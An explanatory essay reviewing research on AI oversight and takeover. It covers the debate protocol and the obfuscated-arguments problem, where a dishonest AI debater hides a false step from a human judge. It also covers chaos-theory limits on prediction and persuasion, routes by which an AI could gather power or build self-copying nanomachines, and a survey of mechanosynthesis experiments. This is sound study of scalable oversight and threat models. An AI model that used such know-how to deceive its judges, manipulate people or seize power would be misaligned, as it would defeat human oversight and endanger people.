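A checker may also refuse to run any program it can't prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by requiring the control strategy to let every harmless program run, and their proof depends on that requirement. Suppose a checker spends an hour searching for a proof that a program is harmless, runs the program if it finds one, and otherwise blocks it. If its proofs are sound, no harmful program gets through. It would probably block the Goldbach program, perhaps needlessly, as well as some valuable programs. A checker that blocked everything would be just as safe but useless. The theorem doesn't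 quantify how much usefulness a cautious checker would have to give up, which is what matters in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues claim in the published abstract of 2021 that "total containment" is impossible, which is a little more careful than the title. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* left that qualification out of its headline, although its text explained that no *single* algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the foundations of AI safety. Alfonseca and colleagues partly agree, noting that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that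 the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the matter.

They also claim that people may not be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived. This claim relies on Rice's theorem, which they describe as covering every property that some programs have and others lack. That description is too broad, since it includes properties such as being less than a hundred lines long, which anyone can check by counting. Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, and it rules out only a test that works for all of them. People can still give a particular machine an exam to see whether it outperforms them.

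### Debate between unlimited AIs

The more hopeful result comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

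In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination would include beaches, prices and the weather in February, but the judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters consider decisive.

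To study the theoretical limits of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of 100 symbols, a judge whose steps equal the cube of the length needs a million steps, while a method whose work doubles with every symbol needs about 10^30. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters arbitrary computing power and assume optimal play, in which each side makes the best move available against an opponent who does the same.

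How much the judge can learn depends on the number of statements. Without any, it can answer only questions that it could solve by itself, a class that complexity theorists call P. If one AI may offer evidence, the judge can also handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them, as with a completed sudoku. If Alice makes a statement x about a question q and Bob replies with y, then Alice wins under optimal play if

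∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means Alice has a statement x for which the judge H decides in her favour, whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there exists" quantifier for Alice or "for all" quantifier for Bob.

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula with a polynomial-time H. Alice chooses the values after each "there exists" and Bob chooses the values after each "for all", so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

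Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20, which is a little over a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. Bob asks her to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so at least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob picks a half where her figure is wrong. They keep halving the range this way, and after 20 divisions Alice is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and test whether that number is prime.

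Bob can do this only if he knows which half contains the error. Any laptop could play his part below 2^20. Below 2^1000, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps, so no physical computer could play either side honestly. They describe their results as analogies and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also warn that the debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. To keep the debaters evenly matched, they suggest having one model play both sides.

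A small experiment came closer to optimal play. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. The honest program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels. Before each move they simulated 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. However, neither program could lie about a pixel's colour, and both could see the whole image.

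*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against taking PSPACE as a description of what a human judge could supervise, and argues that research on supervision should centre on learning. The 2018 theorem shows that an honest winning strategy exists, but not that training would find it.

### One false step in a thousand

The worry about unequal knowledge became concrete when Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics questions. *Debate update* reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters were at first evasive or ambiguous, and that changes to the rules dealt with this. One change let a debater cross-examine a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. But the dishonest side could often still build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem.

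Suppose that Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, but he can only give each step a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks one step at random has the same 0.1% chance of finding the error, and would need to check 500 steps to have an even chance.

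An honest argument of 1,000 true steps looks almost the same. If the judge thinks both kinds of argument are equally likely, then checks a random step and finds it true, the probability that the argument is flawed falls from 50% to about 49.97%. After the judge has found 500 different steps true, it is still 33%.

Barnes and Christiano describe how Alice can hide an error without knowing where it is. To defend a false claim F, she picks some statement A that she thinks is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can say which. She can split each claim again in a similar way, so that a true claim gives two true ones and a false claim gives one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

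Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that people know is composite but have not factored. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is composite, so one of the claims must be false, but knowing which would help greatly in factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because a judge could learn to distrust similar arguments. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

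Unlimited computing power removes the problem. An unbounded Bob can factor the number or work out every step, then name the false one, and he wins when the judge checks it. Unlimited power strengthens both the liar and the honest debater, but the honest debater gains more, because finding an error can take far more computation than hiding it. The arbitrary-intelligence premise is therefore optimistic in this model, and the 2018 theorem is not a worst-case guarantee. A proof that grants both sides unlimited ability can be easier than a proof about two AI systems of realistic ability.

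Barnes and Christiano had earlier used cross-examination to extend that theorem to NEXP, a still larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. They never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that an AI's clever internal concepts would let it work through arguments too long for anyone to read. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust their answers only to problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also make random checks. This means the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument.

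### Limiting the honest side

A more pessimistic model gives unlimited computing power to the liar alone. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that, under their rules, an honest debater who runs in polynomial time still beats such a liar, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the human judge checks only that one. Each step depends on just a few others, so Bob can check them all. If there are 1,000 steps, he does 1,000 easy checks and the judge does one. Alice's unlimited power doesn't help her, because if her conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob will find it. She can't use the trick with RSA-2048 either, because "no factor below X" isn't a single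 step that anyone can check, and writing out a test for every possible factor would take far too long.

Human judgement is noisy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. For example, an AI reviewing research on caffeine and learning might exclude a study and predict that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to raters and compares their answers with the prediction. The number of ratings needed depends on how sensitive the final conclusion is to small errors in such predictions, and it doesn't grow with the length of the review. It can still be too large to collect in practice, although this doesn't affect the proof. With the sensitivity parameter K set to 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million ratings (if its logarithm is natural).

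The drawback is that Alice must spell out an argument that people could, in principle, have checked in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for the AI to produce even when its own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which may overstate what AI systems can do. This generous assumption again makes the safety proof easier.

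If the honest opponent in a debate has limited computing power, it may not be needed. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that such a debate can be reduced to an exchange between one AI and the judge, with the same guarantees. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops such single-AI protocols, in which the AI convinces a judge who can consult human judgement.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the long argument but changes what Bob has to do. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose again that one of 1,000 subclaims is false and nobody can locate it. Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is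 off by only 0.1 percentage points. Her reward is proportional to his error, so it is close to zero. Bob no longer loses for failing to find an error that Alice can't find either.

The 1,000 subclaims are only for illustration. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so each extra subclaim multiplies that factor by eight. In practice, Alice would have to offer a few subclaims at a time and break them down further in later rounds.

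Bob can also defeat honest arguments by expressing slight doubt about many subclaims at once. Honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. When two thirds of a set of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that most do, ρ is 4. When an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be true, ρ is 1,000, and the argument may lose even if it is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

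*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules and strengthens the guarantee. The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support her conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do. If most do not, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a better than 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If she makes similar claims at three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of picking a false claim at every level, and 300 repetitions raise his chance of doing this at least once to about 99%. Checking everything could mean examining 99^3, or 970,299, claims.

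But if Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses. She would lose for the same reason if she made an honest argument that needed every one of its 1,000 steps.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules would need substantially fewer queries. If the best available way of breaking down a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to have a good chance of finding a flaw. For the 1,000-step argument, the debaters therefore can't do much better than going through the steps. The proof assumes that the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking one question at a time, as all earlier theoretical work on debate had assumed. Li and colleagues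 conclude that researchers would have to drop that assumption and use some knowledge of how human judgements are structured to do better.

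## The pinball argument that chaos limits any intelligence

Researchers who study debate assume that an AI has unlimited computing power and ask whether a judge could still supervise it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts ask what a superintelligence would be unable to do. They define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability but still obeying the laws of physics. Any limit on such a mind also applies to every less intelligent one, so they can accept the premise that an AI is arbitrarily intelligent and dispute only what people infer from it.

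They agree that many tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. They are looking for tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, and focus on predicting the future, where they expect extra intelligence to be unusually helpful.

They rely mainly on chaos theory. A system is chaotic if a small uncertainty about its present state grows exponentially with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the popular example of a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat could cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later. A chaotic system need not be random, and Laplace's intellect, which has perfect data, could predict it. A mind with slightly imperfect data eventually becomes unable to predict the system, however well it reasons.

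### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how long "a while" is for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap L of 5 cm between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

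Suppose the player knows the ball's path only to within a small sideways distance δ. The uncertainty grows at each bounce as follows:

1. The disk is curved, so moving the path sideways by δ moves the point of impact around the disk by an angle of at least δ/R.
2. The ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrives. The direction in which it leaves is therefore uncertain by twice as much, or at least 2δ/R.
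3. The ball then travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By the time it arrives, its position is uncertain by at least 2Lδ/R.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If the ball strikes 60 degrees off centre, the uncertainty grows at least tenfold. Heninger also ignores uncertainty about the ball's velocity, which would make prediction even harder.

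An atom is about 10^−10 m wide. If the player knows the ball's position that precisely, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk in the middle or miss it. Better reasoning doesn't help, because someone with a straightedge and compass could already trace the whole path if they knew exactly where the ball started.

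The same relationship gives a general formula for how long a prediction lasts:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the initial uncertainty, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which uncertainty grows. In pinball, T is a number of bounces and λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. A forecaster who starts with an atom's width of uncertainty and can tolerate an error of 2 cm can predict 11.9 bounces.

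Because of the logarithm, predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision. A millionfold improvement, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine predictable bounces. To predict 24 bounces as accurately as 12, the player would have to know the starting position to within 4 × 10^−19 m, about 4,000 times smaller than a proton.

Heninger says that nobody can predict more than 12 bounces, even in principle. He relies on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes. But this limit is much weaker for heavy objects, and a pinball is very heavy by the standards of quantum physics. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties leaves the ball's position at the first disk uncertain by about 10^−17 m, which is small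 enough to predict nearly 22 bounces. An atom's width is still a sensible practical limit on precision, since the ball and the disks are made of atoms. Under either limit, nobody can predict 24 bounces.

An appendix to the AI Impacts post repeats the argument but treats the ball as a quantum wave. The wave spreads at the same rate as the ordinary uncertainty. Once it covers the table, quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place, and Heninger doubts that even a superintelligence could do better.

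### Weather and brains

Outside pinball, Heninger and Johnson's standard example is the weather. Atmospheric simulations have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place. Other estimates put the limit closer to two weeks. Heninger and Johnson say forecasters can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next spring, but we can estimate the odds well from past springs. They think a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

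Whether chaos matters also depends on how fast uncertainty grows. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson say that the slow churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic too, but its uncertainties probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably. Chaos in the mantle therefore does not limit predictions over a human lifetime.

The brain matters more for arguments about AI, but the conclusions about it are much less certain. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reviews the experiments and admits that the answer is less clear than hoped. It rejects as clearly false the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run, since people can predict some of it well in advance. It defends the weaker claim that some aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle.

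Some of their evidence comes from small groups of cells. In one experiment on connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In another, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of humans and salamander larvae. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded to each flash in the same way. Above nine, its response repeated only every two flashes, above 12 only every four, and above 15 it became chaotic. The part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

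The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is ambiguous. Scientists disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or noise, except during epileptic seizures, when the activity is clearly chaotic and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, reported that the question was still open. Its researchers simulated a network in which chaos made neurons fire irregularly from moment to moment, but their firing was regular when averaged over time. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 20 people over 3 to 12 days. Their brains had stable states that predicted what they were doing, with bursts of chaotic activity when their behaviour changed. Both results suggest that a forecaster could learn a good deal about someone's behaviour without following every neuron.

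Heninger and Johnson conclude that, where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within about a second. That figure depends on which rate of error growth governs behaviour. An error of one part in a million doubles about 20 times before it is as large as the quantity being copied. This takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the rate in the guinea pig experiment and 6 to 10 seconds at the rate during a seizure, and neither is long enough to predict a person's behaviour over a week.

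### What this implies for manipulating people

Some people worry that a superintelligence could become arbitrarily good at persuasion. It might simulate the person it wants to influence, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that works best. Heninger and Johnson argue that this method fails if chaos makes such a simulation impossible. They also think chaos would make it harder to find an image or text that triggers a precise response in a person, as researchers can do with image classifiers. They suspect that the upper limit on manipulation is fairly low.

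They suggest checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have managed, but hadn't done so when they wrote. Without such evidence, the inference is weak, because manipulators rarely need to know exactly how someone will respond. Suppose that a fraudulent email fools 1% of the people who read it, and that each of 1,000 employees decides independently. Even if chaos in the employees' brains keeps the sender from predicting who will fall for it, a sender who needs only one of them has a 99.996% chance of succeeding.

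Chaos could still protect a particular person from precise, long-term control. Heninger and Johnson explain that steering a chaotic system requires correcting it faster than its errors grow, using signals of the same kind as the disturbances. If the brain amplified the random motion of its atoms enough to affect behaviour, the controller would need to make atomic-scale corrections inside the skull. If the atomic noise averaged out at some level, such as the firing of neurons, most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the person's surroundings, which somebody else might control. Heninger and Johnson don't know which is true of the brain.

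### Prediction and control

Heninger anticipates the question of how some players become so much better at pinball than others. Professionals, he explains, catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the part of the table where the ball's path is chaotic. He still concludes that no strategy can produce reliably good play when the player cannot predict where the ball will go.

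Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, replied that this doesn't follow. Heninger's calculation describes a table with nobody playing, but he draws a conclusion about skill. Gwern pointed out that Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion from a limit of 120 bounces, or 1,200, so the calculation doesn't support it. According to Gwern, professional players can keep a ball in play for days, and fatigue is what mainly stops them. Gwern is right on this point. Heninger found a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the ball, but the players' scores show that this isn't a limit on how well they can play.

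On Heninger's pinball table, a machine could control the ball without predicting more than one bounce ahead. Suppose it can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back on course after every bounce, and that the uncertainty grows exactly fivefold each time. If the machine does nothing after the launch, the error exceeds the radius of a disk by the fourth bounce. If it corrects the ball every time, the error grows only from 0.1 mm to 0.5 mm before the machine brings it back to 0.1 mm, and the ball can continue indefinitely.

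Engineers already use this kind of feedback. Gwern's examples include experimental fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple controllers hold in place hot plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. An upside-down pendulum can even stay upright without anyone measuring it, if its pivot vibrates fast enough. *Chaos control* (Ott, 1998) describes a branch of science devoted to steering chaotic systems. One of its methods uses the fact that such a system keeps passing close to paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The controller waits until the system is near one of these paths and then keeps it there with small nudges. These nudges work because the system is sensitive to small disturbances, which is also why it is hard to predict.

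Critics of the pinball argument often quote the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that what we cannot predict, we shall control. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* traces the saying to a paraphrase by the physicist Freeman Dyson in a 1988 book. Von Neumann's hopes of controlling the weather remain largely unfulfilled, so the saying is better as a description of feedback than as a forecast.

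Gwern also argues that an agent can often prepare for events it can't predict. A government that can't forecast hurricanes decades ahead can stop subsidising insurance for coastal homes, so that fewer people live where hurricanes strike. And an AI whose only goal was a high pinball score could avoid the limit of 12 bounces by paying a professional to play, moving the ball with a magnet, or opening the machine and changing the number on the display.

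Heninger and Johnson accept more of this than the pinball post suggests. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove a complicated system is chaotic, that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and that people can sometimes control it. They therefore expect fewer systems to be truly unpredictable than to be chaotic. They also say that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or keeping the ball out of the chaotic region.

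However, feedback works only if the controller can observe the system and act on it again before the error grows too large. The pinball machine in the example above would fail if someone covered its camera for four bounces. Steering is also harder when the target resists. Unlike a pinball, a rival company or an army notices when things go wrong for it and corrects them, perhaps without discovering who caused the trouble.

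### Whether an AI has to predict everything

Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is that Heninger and Johnson conflate being far more capable than people with being omniscient. He imagines an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually bright and conscientious people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal, working together and operating trillions of robots. It couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would leave no doubt that abilities far beyond those of humans are possible.

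Byrnes also thinks it would be crazy to expect anyone to forecast a particular person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, so he doesn't think it matters much if chaos prevents it. He is equally sceptical of Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that brains may depend on chaos for some of their abilities, which would make human-level AI harder to build. If a brain uses chaos as a source of randomness, he replies, a computer can use a random number generator. This counters the claim that AI can't match people in general, but it doesn't show that anyone could copy a particular brain and predict what it will do next.

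Other critics point out that an AI trying to take power would be competing against people, who are also limited by chaos, so it may win by predicting slightly further than they can. On Heninger's table, a player who can measure to 0.1 mm and tolerate an error of 2 cm can predict about three bounces. A player who measures 1,000 times more precisely can predict about seven and a half. The extra precision adds only about four bounces, but the second player would still win a contest to predict the fifth. How much such an advantage is worth depends on the contest. A Go player with unlimited intelligence, restricted to legal moves, would still lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones. People may hold comparable advantages over an AI in money, weapons and control of the electricity supply, though they could also give those advantages away.

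A broader objection to the argument from chaos is that if chaos is common and nobody can plan without predicting, people shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they build bridges and run airlines. To show that an AI couldn't do much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world and that what remains is unpredictable and uncontrollable. Nobody has shown this, and continued progress in science suggests otherwise. But Heninger and Johnson don't claim that AI couldn't do much better than people. They reject the idea that humans with specialised AI tools could match a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. The objection works only against readers who conclude from limits on some predictions that an AI would be similarly limited in everything.

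### Which takeover plans chaos rules out

Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024) describes using chaos theory to rule out solutions before anyone wastes time on them. An engineer may never be certain that a physical system is chaotic, but if the simplified equations behind a proposal are chaotic, the real system is unlikely to be more predictable. Someone assessing an AI takeover scenario can apply the same check to each step by asking what the AI has to predict, how fast its errors would grow, and whether it could correct them.

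Heninger and Johnson most want to rule out a story they know only from conversation, and it fails this check. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its user speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet. That sets off a chain of events too complicated for people to follow, which ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. The AI would have to know in advance how each person would react to the last, with no chance to intervene along the way. Making it more intelligent wouldn't supply the missing information. The same objection applies to a plan to start a storm that destroys a particular city two months later, if the AI can't adjust the weather in between.

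Most of the routes to power in the basic risk argument don't depend on such predictions. An AI that earns money can abandon investments that do badly. One that breaks into computers works with machines designed to prevent chaos, since a stored bit is meant to stay 0 or 1 until a program changes it. One that develops a weapon can test a design and revise it. An AI that is a little better than people at gaining influence needs only favourable odds and enough attempts to accumulate it gradually.

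Being able to correct mistakes can make an AI's plan much more likely to succeed, even if the AI gets no better at predicting. Suppose all 20 steps of a plan must succeed, and each attempt at a step has an independent 90% chance of success. If the AI has to set everything in motion at the start and can't intervene, the plan has a 12% chance of success. If it can see when a step has failed and can attempt each step up to three times, the chance is 98%.

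A failed attempt may alert people, so an AI that has to stay hidden may get only one try at some steps. An AI that can send just one message and never sees the result is weaker still. Cutting off an AI's observations is a safeguard that greater intelligence can't overcome when a plan depends on a long chain of unpredictable reactions, much as unlimited computing power can't recover a message encrypted with a one-time pad. The safeguard fails if the AI can hold a long conversation with its user, because each reply gives it new information and another chance to act.

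## The nanotechnology scenario and claims about what a superintelligence could do

An AI that can test its designs and correct its mistakes doesn't have to predict a chaotic world far in advance, but it does need a design that works. Arguments about existential risk often go from the premise that an AI is far more intelligent than people to the conclusion that it could do something no person has managed. A much-disputed example is molecular nanotechnology, which would build complicated machines one atom or molecule at a time.

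Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as an example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In his scenario, an AI gets an unwitting person to combine some custom-made biological molecules, which form a microscopic factory. The factory builds tiny machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, not as a prediction of its method. He claims that a system with enough cognitive power, and some reasonable way of influencing the world, "will not find it difficult" to become overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure. He chose nanotechnology because he thinks earlier analysis has shown that physics allows at least this much. A superintelligence might find a better method that nobody has thought of.

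Yudkowsky's scenario is meant as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so the objection that an AI would probably do something else does not refute it. But a lower bound has to be achievable. To show that an athlete can jump at least two metres, someone has to show that the athlete can clear two metres, even if the real limit is higher. If no AI could build these machines in the time it had, the scenario would set no lower bound, and Yudkowsky would need another example.

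### titotal's check of the research

Yudkowsky calls the machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal looked for the science behind the phrase and found no use of it before a tweet by Yudkowsky in 2021. The scenario is older, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out. There is also real research on something close to it, called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Chemists normally let molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas. In mechanosynthesis, a tool pushes a reactive molecule into an exact position so that it bonds there. "Diamondoid" here means diamond or a similarly stiff material.

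The main attempt to build a nanofactory was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned first to place atoms on diamond, then to assemble complex structures, run huge numbers of tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030.

The plan depends on running tools in parallel. A cube of diamond one micrometre across, roughly the size of a bacterium, contains about 176 billion atoms. A single tool that placed two atoms a second would take about 2,800 years to build it.

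titotal found that every publication the collaboration listed was theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool that sets down a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. At this scale a tool can't simply grip the pair and let go. It has to bond to the pair, press it onto the surface until the pair bonds there too, and then tear itself away. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand off. In the simulation, the surface bonds formed easily, but pulling the tool back often took the carbon with it. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and concluded that the germanium tool would always succeed, which titotal found hard to believe.

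Only one team tried experiments, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started out as a critic of the idea. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had yielded only a few blurry images. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, the experimenter can often fix it by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without a clear image, they couldn't tell whether an atom had ended up in the right place. The team moved on to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have faded away in the early 2010s.

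titotal concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone could build them at all. AI would speed up the work, but laboratories would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. A hostile AI that relied on this technology would be choosing a poor plan, and people would have a very good chance of noticing. titotal, who doesn't specialise in mechanosynthesis, presents all this as a guess. Moriarty also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Earlier forecasts by enthusiasts had failed, including one from 1999 in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

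### What laboratories have done since

Some of titotal's evidence is now out of date. *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (2024) reported the first observation of individual carbon atoms on a diamond surface, which is directly relevant to the problem that stopped Moriarty's team.

A larger advance came from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) usually moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. They instead stood tall molecules on one piece of silicon and moved a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule could both image the chip and deliver carbon to it.

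To place a pair, they did the following:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a reactive site.
2. They stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, which exposed its pair of carbon atoms.
3. They switched off the voltage and brought the chip towards the molecule, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt.
4. After each attempt they took an image, and they stopped when it showed that the tool had changed.

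This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also arranged nine pairs in an X and added further pairs to carbon already on the surface, making four-atom chains. Success rates for the steps ranged from 84% to 97%.

In 2023 titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. Cowie and colleagues have since done it on silicon, which titotal had suggested might be more useful to study than diamond. But they worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and Future Timeline (2026), a website about emerging technology, noted that their paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The X contains 18 carbon atoms. At their success rate for a single pair, the chance of placing 100 pairs in a row without an error is about one in a thousand. The work achieves something like the collaboration's first step, on an easier material, and the self-copying factory is still a long way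 off.

### Physics, experiments and design

An AI trying to build such a factory would face three kinds of obstacle: limits set by physics, facts that only experiments can reveal, and the work of designing it.

No amount of intelligence can build a machine that physics rules out. *grey goo is unlikely* gives the example of a microscopic 3D printer. Most ordinary 3D printers melt their material, but large differences in temperature can't last across such tiny distances. The essay also points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, so a machine made largely of something rare would have trouble copying itself in the wild. A more intelligent designer might find a machine that needs neither melting nor rare elements, but couldn't remove these limits.

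Nobody knows whether physics allows a self-copying factory made of diamond. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, the old dispute was about whether physics and chemistry permit reliable mechanical control of reactions, and the new experiments have begun to resolve it. They don't show that someone could combine billions of such reactions into a factory. In the comments on titotal's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave about an 80% chance that a diamond-like factory is possible in principle, while titotal put it at no more than 10%. But both were about 95% confident that some material would allow a self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive.

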